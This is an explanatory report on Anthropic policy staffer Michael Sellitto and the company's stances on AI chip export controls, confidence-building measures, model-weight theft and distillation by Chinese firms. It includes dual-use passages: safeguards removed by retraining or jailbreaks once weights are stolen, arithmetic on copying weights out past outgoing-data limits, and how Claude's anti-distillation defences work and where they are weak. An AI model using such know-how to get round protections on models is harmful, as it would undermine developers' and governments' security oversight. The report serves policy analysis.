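# Michael Sellitto on AI, national security, export controls and competition with China

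## Michael Sellitto's career and his own public record

Michael Sellitto is a former US government official who works on international policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In 2023 his job was to study how AI affects national competitiveness, international relations and international security, according to *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a participant page from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). Anthropic takes strong public positions on these subjects, including support for strict limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Sellitto represents the company, but most of its public arguments have appeared under other people's names.

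### Career and titles

Sellitto studied finance and management at New York University and public policy at Harvard. At the State Department he worked in the Bureau of Counterterrorism and as special assistant to two deputy secretaries, William J. Burns and Antony Blinken, whom he advised on South and Central Asia, cyber policy and counterterrorism. From 2015 to 2018 he was Director for Cybersecurity Policy on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. According to the fullest biography, CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*, he promoted a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace to other countries. The framework rested partly on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and incident sharing, which rivals use to lower the risk of accidental conflict. He returned to that idea at Anthropic. Between the NSC and Anthropic,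 he was the first employee and founding deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. *Michael Sellitto*, on the organisation-chart site The Org, dates his start at Anthropic to June 2022.

He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow. CNAS publishes its own research on AI and China, but its papers, like Anthropic's, are not his personal statements.

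His title has changed at least twice. SCAI listed him as Head of Geopolitics and Security in December 2023. By November 2024 he was Head of Global Affairs, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Michael Sellitto*, and CNAS still uses that title. The Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto* lists him as Head of International Policy for 2026. The institute prints the biographies speakers supply, so this is presumably how he describes the job himself. The Org lists him as Head of Global Affairs from June 2022 onward, which conflicts with the SCAI page, so its start date may be unreliable.

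Sellitto's newest title may be related to a reorganisation above him. Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer on August 4, 2026, as Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic put him in charge of policy, strategic international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. No announcement turned up linking his appointment to Sellitto's change of title, so the connection is a guess.

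### Who else speaks for Anthropic

When Cuéllar joined the company, several people there already spoke publicly on international security. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who testified before the Senate on July 25, 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023). At a closed lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced nothing binding. That September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* that Amodei was about to address the council by video link.

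Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy in 2025, testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, also answered a written question from Representative Seth Moulton about which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable, a subject within Sellitto's field. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security on President Biden's National Security Council staff, leads the company's national security policy. In 2026 a former general counsel took a role coordinating with international governments, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. A phrase like "Anthropic's view on China" may therefore refer to the views of any of half a dozen people.

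### Compute, export controls, model weights and distillation

Four terms recur in everything these people say about security.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It matters to national security because frontier models need a great deal of it, few companies can make the best chips, and chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop. Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. They may apply to particular buyers or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls relevant to AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which Sellitto co-authored, explains that governments turn to hardware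 first because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs about as much as moving a large file. A company that runs its own model can screen requests with separate filters and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but someone who steals the weights escapes this supervision and can remove the filters. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to researchers, an attacker with the weights can also always find a "jailbreak", an input that defeats the safeguards trained into the model itself. Further training can also defeat these safeguards. Shoker and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, an openly available model that someone retrained on posts from the message board 4chan.

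Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not its weights. Distillation doesn't involve moving chips across a border or breaking into a server, and the questions can look like those of an ordinary paying customer. The developer still needs compute, though less than it would need to reach the same level alone. A government that restricts chips therefore also has reason to worry about theft and distillation, since both let a rival skip some of the computation it would otherwise need chips for.

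### The 2023 paper on confidence-building measures

Sellitto has said little publicly in his own name on these subjects. A search found one paper he co-wrote, two remarks quoted by a reporter in 2023, and a handful of speaker pages that don't include any remarks. The only item it found from him on chip exports was a paragraph in the joint paper, and it found nothing in his name on stolen weights, distillation or government use of AI. He may well have views on all of them, and since his job is talking to governments, he will do much of it in private. But nearly everything public on those subjects comes from Anthropic as a company or from his colleagues.

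The paper is the proceedings of a workshop convened by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. It appeared in August 2023 with 23 named authors from ten institutions, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several think tanks. Sellitto and Marina Favaro were the two from Anthropic.

Confidence-building measures became popular in the Cold War, when rival governments set up direct telephone lines, invited each other's observers to military exercises and agreed how their navies should behave when they met at sea. Shoker and colleagues wanted equivalents for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They feared malfunctions, reckless use by commanders, and wars that start because neither side understands what the other's machines are doing. Their main historical case is Iran Air Flight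 655. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's Aegis system misidentified it. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he trusted the system over his own judgement and said nothing. Aegis corrected the error before the shootdown, but the crew stuck with the first identification.

The authors prefer informal measures to a treaty because informal measures need fewer parties, cost less to negotiate, and are easier to change as the technology changes. UN talks on conventional weapons also leave out systems that aren't weapons but can still affect how a crisis unfolds.

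A hotline would let officials tell each other in advance which lines not to cross and, in a crisis, establish who or what had caused an incident. But it helps only if both sides answer, and in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The paper reports two explanations: some researchers thought the Chinese military regards such channels as a disadvantage, while another pointed to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake. A third major military power might also exploit a crisis conversation between the other two.

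Incident sharing would use a common database of accidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's. The participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why a company or state would report one, or how anyone could check the reports without exposing trade secrets or users' data. They pointed to anonymised data, trusted third parties and existing cybersecurity emergency response teams.

System cards set out a model's intended uses, limits and test results. They reveal something about its capability without giving outsiders the model. For military systems, the authors want the cards to also cover how operators may rely on the machine too much. But outsiders can rarely verify a card, and a hostile state has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate. Under a more modest proposal, a government would only publish how it tests and approves military AI, or name the officials who must sign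 off on the most worrying uses.

Provenance tools address forged content, such as the fake video of March 2022 in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A cryptographic record attached to a file can show which model made it and what edits followed. A watermark hides a pattern in the output itself, but paraphrasing can remove one from a text, ordinary image compression can remove some from a picture, and a forger can add one to genuine material. Some states also like deniability and will not want their own forgeries labelled. Still, a government can unilaterally promise to mark the content it uses in diplomacy.

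Joint exercises take two forms. In collaborative red teaming, people deliberately attack a model to learn what harmful things it will do. In a table-top exercise, officials play through an imagined crisis and learn how the other side would respond. NATO's cyber defence centre already hosts a yearly exercise, Locked Shields, which drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. The authors suggest adding foundation models to it. They concede that even a simulation is hard to arrange between states that distrust each other.

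Finally, AI companies could share datasets of requests that a model should refuse, such as those about chemical or biological weapons, along with tests that check whether it does. US arms regulations restrict some of this information, so many companies test only with material the rules don't cover. Refusals also protect only against known dangers. A more basic problem is that the paper assumes safety research and performance research are separate, so that rivals can share one and keep the other private. A good test for weapons knowledge belongs partly to both, because rivals can also use it to learn what the model can do.

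In a paragraph under verification, the authors write that US export controls on chips are not necessarily confidence-building measures. Better algorithms, cheap access to models over the internet and open-source alternatives make hardware controls "likely to be insufficient for preventing misuse". Denying a state some technology also doesn't change how it behaves with what it already has. This is narrower than a case against chip controls, because a measure can fail to stop misuse and still slow a rival's progress. That is the usual argument for the controls, and the paper does not address it.

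The proceedings end with three wider obstacles. Diplomats cannot give assurances about capabilities they do not know their own countries have. Nobody has settled who would run the measures. Participants suggested new government offices and an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but noted that the analogy may mislead. The hardest obstacle is incentives. The proposed reward for accepting monitoring was access to shared data, which offers little to the United States and China because they already have plenty. Those two states matter most here, so this looks like the weakest point in the scheme. The rest of the case relies on Cold War precedent, because in 2023 nobody had tried most of these measures on foundation models.

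It is unclear how much of the paper is Sellitto's work. The authors state that everyone listed contributed substantively, but a contribution could consist of ideas at the workshop, writing, or editorial comments. Only the first two names are in order of contribution; the rest are alphabetical. The authors also disclaim any link between the paper and their employers' views. Sellitto's authorship shows that he took part and was content to have his name on the result, but not that he wrote or would defend any particular sentence, including the one on hardware controls. The subject fits his earlier work promoting cyber stability at the White House, though the authors left out cyber risks because they thought those deserved a separate forum.

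### Press, panels and hearings

CNAS misleadingly lists three press items as "By Michael Sellitto". One of them, CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, is an August 2023 news report that quotes Sellitto among many others. CNAS names the journalist, Groll (2023), in its entry for the report.

The report concerns a contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, where about 2,200 people spent three days attacking chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," Sellitto told CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had a large evaluation team but still needed people of varied backgrounds to test a model from different angles. The contest partly supported his view. A German doctoral student found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English, which a team working only in English would probably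 miss. But having more testers does not settle what counts as a failure. When one model ranked doctors above other professions, the judges could not agree whether it had failed, and the head of safety at Cohere, which also took part, called red teaming for language models "super poorly defined". The White House had to persuade the companies to take part, and one organiser found their terms for access more constraining than he would have liked.

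*Hackers in Vegas take on AI*, also on the CNAS list, appears from its title to cover the same contest. The remaining item is *AI & Tech Brief: Pacing AI without Washington*, an edition of a newsletter from WP Intelligence, a Washington Post service. The journalist Guggenheim (2026) signed the newsletter's July 14, 2026 edition. Sellitto is probably quoted in the "Pacing" edition too, perhaps on the proposal to slow AI development, but a search did not find that edition, so there is no basis for crediting him with its argument.

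Sellitto was at a Paris Peace Forum round table on November 11, 2024 that assessed companies' voluntary commitments on AI, and the Milken Institute listed him as a speaker for its 2026 Asia Summit. No remarks of his from either event turned up, nor did any hearing with him as a witness. Anthropic has appeared before legislators both in Washington and abroad. On July 14, 2026, it went before the European Parliament's internal market committee to discuss US control over access to frontier models, as White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

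## The argument over chip export controls

Sellitto's public record on chips consists of the paragraph on hardware controls in the 2023 workshop paper. Anthropic has campaigned for stricter controls since at least March 2025, mainly through Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and, above all, Tarun Chhabra.

### Why Anthropic wants to limit chip sales

Anthropic's reasoning starts from frontier AI's need for compute. The United States and its allies can decide who gets the best chips because American companies design them, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make advanced chips at scale. If these countries refuse to sell to China, Chinese developers should fall behind. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools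 was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

The word "controllable" matters because Washington can refuse an export licence for chips but can't do much about Chinese power stations or universities. Chhabra says China is ahead in much else that AI needs. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it trains far more science and engineering graduates.

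The argument also depends on timing. *Securing America's compute advantage* (Anthropic, 2025) predicted that American chips would keep improving while Chinese progress slowed, so that by 2027 countries with older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. The post cites a trend of computing power doubling every two years. At that rate a tenfold gap takes more than six years to open, so the estimate fits a country stuck with chips from about 2020. Chinese companies had already bought better ones, so tenfold looks high. In a longer document of the same date, Anthropic estimated that "powerful AI" might emerge by 2027. A few years' lead in chips is worth far more if that is right than if such systems are decades away.

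### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House request for comments on its AI action plan. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, the company asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that existing controls did not cover and that Nvidia was selling to China. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Generation matters because developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well.

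Anthropic also wanted countries to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting any data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to align their export controls with those of the US, take security measures and ban their companies from working with the Chinese military.

By September 2025 the government had decided to license sales of the H20 to China, so the H20 request had succeeded only briefly, if at all. Clark told Congress that Anthropic was "very concerned". He cited an estimate that the H20 runs models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20 per cent faster than the H100, which the government did restrict. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion of H20 chips in the first quarter of 2025.

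Anthropic's second submission, in April 2025, dealt with the Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on January 13, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies in Tier 1, some limits on most other countries in Tier 2, and strict controls on adversaries in Tier 3. It also covered model weights and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, set security requirements for storing advanced chips.

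Anthropic supported the rule and asked for three changes. The first would have loosened it by letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments. The second would have lowered the amount that a Tier 2 buyer could order without a licence, which was then equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million. A smuggler could place several orders just under that limit, and these orders didn't count towards a country's cap. Anthropic didn't propose a new limit and wanted an interagency committee to choose one. The third change was more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

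In the April post, Anthropic also made an industrial argument, separate from the one about China. The American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and Anthropic feared that the country's share of AI data centres would fall too. It liked the rule's caps on foreign compute partly because they would push companies to build in the United States. That is also a reason to limit sales to friendly countries, some of which objected.

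BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, it announced that it would drop the rule and write a replacement, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. It formally rescinded most of the text a year and a half later. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

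By the time Chhabra testified on December 2, 2025, Anthropic's requests had moved from tiers of countries to China itself. The Trump administration had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and Chhabra urged it to block sales of anything close in performance, including the older H200. He also wanted allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and to stop supplying parts and servicing for machines Chinese factories already owned. He considered equipment the more durable leverage because a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, while a full set of machines lets it make chips for years. He asked Congress to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they couldn't import, and proposed voluntary standards for "trusted AI" among allies.

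### The case against the controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the controls to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the controls were pushing American chipmakers out of China, which he called the world's largest market, and that the Diffusion Rule would force them to retreat from the rest of the world too. He said that customers would still want chips, and that Huawei was "already stepping in" and building AI data centres in third countries. An Nvidia spokesperson added that China has half of the world's AI researchers. On this view, the controls cannot stop Chinese AI, and they give Huawei the customers that Nvidia loses.

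The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, argues that tighter controls would weaken American technology's position in world markets. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the general objection that strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology, which may end up better than America's. The alternative is to export as much as possible, so that everyone builds on American chips and software.

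Chhabra replied that China will not accept such dependence. Under its "dual circulation" strategy, China aims to become independent of foreign supplies while other countries come to rely on Chinese ones, so it would buy American chips only until it could replace them. He compared this to 5G networks, arguing that foreign suppliers had filled China's gaps until its subsidised companies could drive them out.

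Much of this dispute depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of factories. If it can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales in China take nothing from Huawei and add to China's compute. Advanced chips are hard to make without ASML's machines, which suggests that factories are the tighter limit at present. Nvidia's argument is stronger over ten or fifteen years, since a protected home market would pay for a great deal of Huawei's research. Anthropic can answer that the crucial period will be over by then, but someone who doubts its forecast has much less reason to accept this drawback.

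Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, and it accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that might otherwise go abroad. But it gave up business in September 2025 by barring companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models, and its support for the controls puts it at odds with Nvidia, which Semafor describes as a major investor in Anthropic.

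### What DeepSeek's hardware shows

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that could compete with American ones in mathematics. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model, V3, on Nvidia H800 chips. Clark thought the company had probably obtained them before stricter controls took effect in October 2023.

If DeepSeek got its chips before those controls took effect, R1's success doesn't show that they failed or that they worked. Anthropic's April post makes its case under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work", but it also says, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek "likely used frontier chips".

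The main support for Anthropic's reading is that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called chips the company's main constraint. Anthropic and Clark both cite a figure of up to four times, but not always for the same thing. Clark wrote in one answer that Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power to match American results, and in another that DeepSeek works at a fourfold compute disadvantage. Having less compute would be a direct effect of chip controls, but needing more of it for the same result would mostly be a sign of less efficient methods, which the controls don't cause.

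Better evidence comes from press reports, cited by Clark, that DeepSeek later delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. One would expect this if the controls were working and Huawei's chips could not yet replace the restricted ones. But it is a single case, and Clark was relying on journalists' accounts of events inside a private company.

### Smuggling

Anthropic said in its April post that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia's spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said that nobody moves "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" that way. The two companies were partly talking about different objects, since a processor fits under clothing but a complete AI server does not. The anecdotes may be true, but they are little evidence of how China would obtain enough hardware to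 train a frontier model.

Smuggling through shell companies and resold servers matters more. Clark pointed to a $390 million scheme in Singapore, which he said was meant to send servers to DeepSeek. Singapore's prosecutors were treating it as a fraud case in March 2025, so at that stage it was an allegation. Anthropic also wrote of documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total. These sums are large for smuggling, but three Chinese companies offered $16 billion for H20s in one quarter. On these figures, the decision about what Nvidia may legally sell matters more than the smuggling detected so far, though nobody knows how much has gone undetected.

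Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*. Nvidia had mocked Anthropic over smuggling, but the two companies now agree that it happens. Huang's testimony doesn't establish how much of China's compute comes from smuggled chips.

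### Chinese chip output and the gap between models

Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies produced far more of them, probably about 100 times as many. Together, these figures would mean that American designs added several hundred times as much new computing power as Chinese ones. He cited June 2025 testimony by two members of the Trump administration, Jeffrey Kessler and Howard Lutnick. No more recent estimate of Chinese output was found, and Huawei has had a year and a half since June 2025 to expand.

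Even if the ratio was right, it overstates the difference in what developers can use. It counts American-designed chips sold all over the world, and it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

The gap between models is much smaller. Anthropic tested R1 and concluded that it had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Anthropic then tested an updated version released in May 2025 and still found a lag of about six months in most areas. These estimates come from a company that competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls, though such a company might also have been tempted to report a larger lead. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

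A gap of several hundred times in chip production has so far led to a gap of only months between the best models. Distillation may be part of the reason, and Chhabra blamed it for letting Chinese laboratories stay close despite having less compute. Older stocks of chips and good engineering probably explain some of the rest. The hardware gap may make more difference to how many people a Chinese company can serve, since every answer a model gives takes computing power. Clark made that point about the H20, which he feared would help Chinese companies offer AI services around the world.

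Chhabra argued that the important question is where the competition would stand if there had been no controls. The question is reasonable, but no one can observe the answer, and a defender of the controls can treat either Chinese success or Chinese failure as a reason to keep them.

### H200 sales to China

Six weeks after Chhabra asked the government not to allow H200 exports, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule has been in force since January 15, 2026, but BIS must still approve each licence.

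The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. These conditions protect American buyers from shortages fairly well, but they protect less well against what Anthropic fears, because half of the American volume of a powerful chip would still add a great deal to China's compute.

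The relaxation applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company seeks to use the same chips in a third country, so the company may find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

Amodei attacked the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos five days later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is poor because a chip, unlike a single-use nuclear weapon, can run a hospital's software as easily as a military program. The debate is about how much risk to accept for the sake of civilian uses.

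### Three bills and the break with ITI

Because BIS can change its rules quickly, supporters of the controls turned to Congress. In September 2026 Anthropic left ITI after the group asked the Senate and House armed services committees to strip three bills from the annual defence policy bill. Anthropic supports all three, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and wait for its review before approving licences to send sensitive chips to adversary countries. Axios reports that the review period would be 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. ITI called even the shorter period "an eternity". Because chips improve so quickly, such a delay could work much like a ban. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips so that the government could find out when one had been diverted. The MATCH Act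 would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, much as Chhabra had asked.

ITI said its members broadly agreed that the bills "undermine the American tech stack". But Anthropic is far from their only supporter. All three passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial backing from both parties, and conservative groups such as Heritage Action support them. The White House gave technical help, and by early September the bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defence bill, awaiting action on the Senate floor. No report of a later vote turned up.

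### The Remote Access Rule

BIS acted without Congress on another of Chhabra's requests. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access. BIS (2026) announced a rule against it in a press release dated November 15, 2026. It filed the text the next day, which explains why some accounts date the rule to November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, even though it is a Commerce Department rule.

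Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in countries under an American arms embargo. On Morrison Foerster's broader reading, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule would reach that figure. Operators can't avoid the licence requirement by splitting the work between sites that run as one system.

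Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS believes chips may be diverted. It exempts many shipments to American-owned companies in those countries. The licence requirement resembles Anthropic's 2025 request for closer checks on countries with a smuggling risk, though there is no evidence that the company influenced the text.

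Enforcement will be harder than stopping a physical shipment, because the original exporter's duty depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers, and a Chinese company can hide its involvement by using a subsidiary or a reseller. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be the main points of contention. The same rule finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the export classification for model weights.

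## Keeping AI models from theft, copying and foreign access

Sellitto spent three years on cybersecurity policy at the White House, but his closest public comment on states stealing AI models seems to be a remark about hackers. In August 2023, Politico quoted him as saying that the hacker conventions DEF CON and Black Hat had gone from fringe events to ones where governments participate "in a really significant way" (Chatterjee, 2023). He was talking about outsiders testing models, not about keeping foreign intelligence services out. A search found no comment from him on the government's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models.

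A rival that can't build a frontier model can get the abilities of one in three ways. It can steal the weights, train its own model on the stronger model's answers (distillation), or use the stronger model as a customer, under a false name if necessary. Anthropic can end a customer's use immediately by closing the account. If the customer is distilling the model, closing the account stops it from collecting more answers, but it keeps whatever it has already trained. Stolen weights can't be recovered, and Anthropic has made the same point about weights that developers publish deliberately, which nobody can withdraw.

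### Stealing the weights

The usual measure of how well AI models are protected is a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, where Nevo, Karpur and colleagues ranked defences by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who go after easy targets, and level 3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations. A state that badly wants a particular model can recruit an employee or use software flaws nobody else knows about. Nevo discussed both methods in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, along with ways into networks that have no internet connection.

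Anthropic's current standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The May 2025 text required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal model weights. Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month by excluding more insiders. The earlier version had left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one left out all insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders of any kind, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

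The scope was much the same in the company's second Risk Report, from August 2026. A security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, but without protection against the best insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes. This is candid, but it weakens the company's case on China, because Anthropic wants Washington to keep chips from the Chinese state and does not claim that it could keep its own weights from that state's best hackers.

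Anthropic has also stopped promising to close the gap alone. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives RAND-level security as an example. Anthropic now lists Level 4 among the measures it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendation but thought Anthropic should try very hard to do whatever it wants others to do.

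Anthropic's reasoning seems weaker for security than for other precautions. A company that protects its weights keeps its lead over would-be thieves, even if its competitors are careless. But expensive protection at one company achieves much less if a thief can take an equally good model from a company with weaker security.

The August report names ten controls on the weights. They include two-person approval for access, lists of the only programs allowed to run, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six, so outsiders can't judge how well any one control works.

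Limiting the rate at which data can leave a system gives defenders more time to detect the theft of a model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours and might finish before anyone had read the alerts. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, and the thief would have to stay hidden throughout. The limit interferes fairly little with ordinary use because a model's answers are mostly text, which is tiny compared with the weights.

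A cap of one megabit per second on outgoing traffic would have to apply to individual machines or small groups of them, because a company with millions of customers sends out far more than that in total. Someone who controlled a hundred machines, each with that cap, could get the terabyte of weights out in under a day. Compressing the weights first would make it faster. The cap also would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

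Anthropic expects the risk of model theft to grow. It is renting computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, and AI is giving attackers better tools. The company also points out that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly make theft more attractive by comparison.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. That is about 670 exchanges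 per account, which a busy paying customer could easily reach, so a company that looks at accounts one at a time will miss much of this activity.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They are right that it is standard. Developers everywhere use it, often to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But that defense doesn't address fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the Americans also complained about.

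It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them gave a measurement, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies learned from what they took.

Anthropic has tested whether the method works. It trained base models, which have not yet been turned into usable assistants, on records of Claude's real conversations, and compared the results with and without its defences. One defence replaces Claude's private reasoning with a summary. Another uses a smaller model to shorten and paraphrase what Claude writes between tool uses. With the defences on, the copies improved clearly less at programming and offensive cybersecurity, though results in biology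 were mixed. So a competitor can improve its model by training on Claude's transcripts. The experiment doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's ability came that way, and the two Reuters sources' more modest answer fits the evidence better than the official's.

The defences are also new. Anthropic describes them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, and when it wrote the August report, the paraphrasing covered only its Fable 5 model. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) disclosed one case of illicit distillation involving Fable or a model of the same class.

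### Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. The new rule, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), applies to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. The company worried that a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could buy access for a parent in Beijing, and that Chinese law could require the parent to help the intelligence services.

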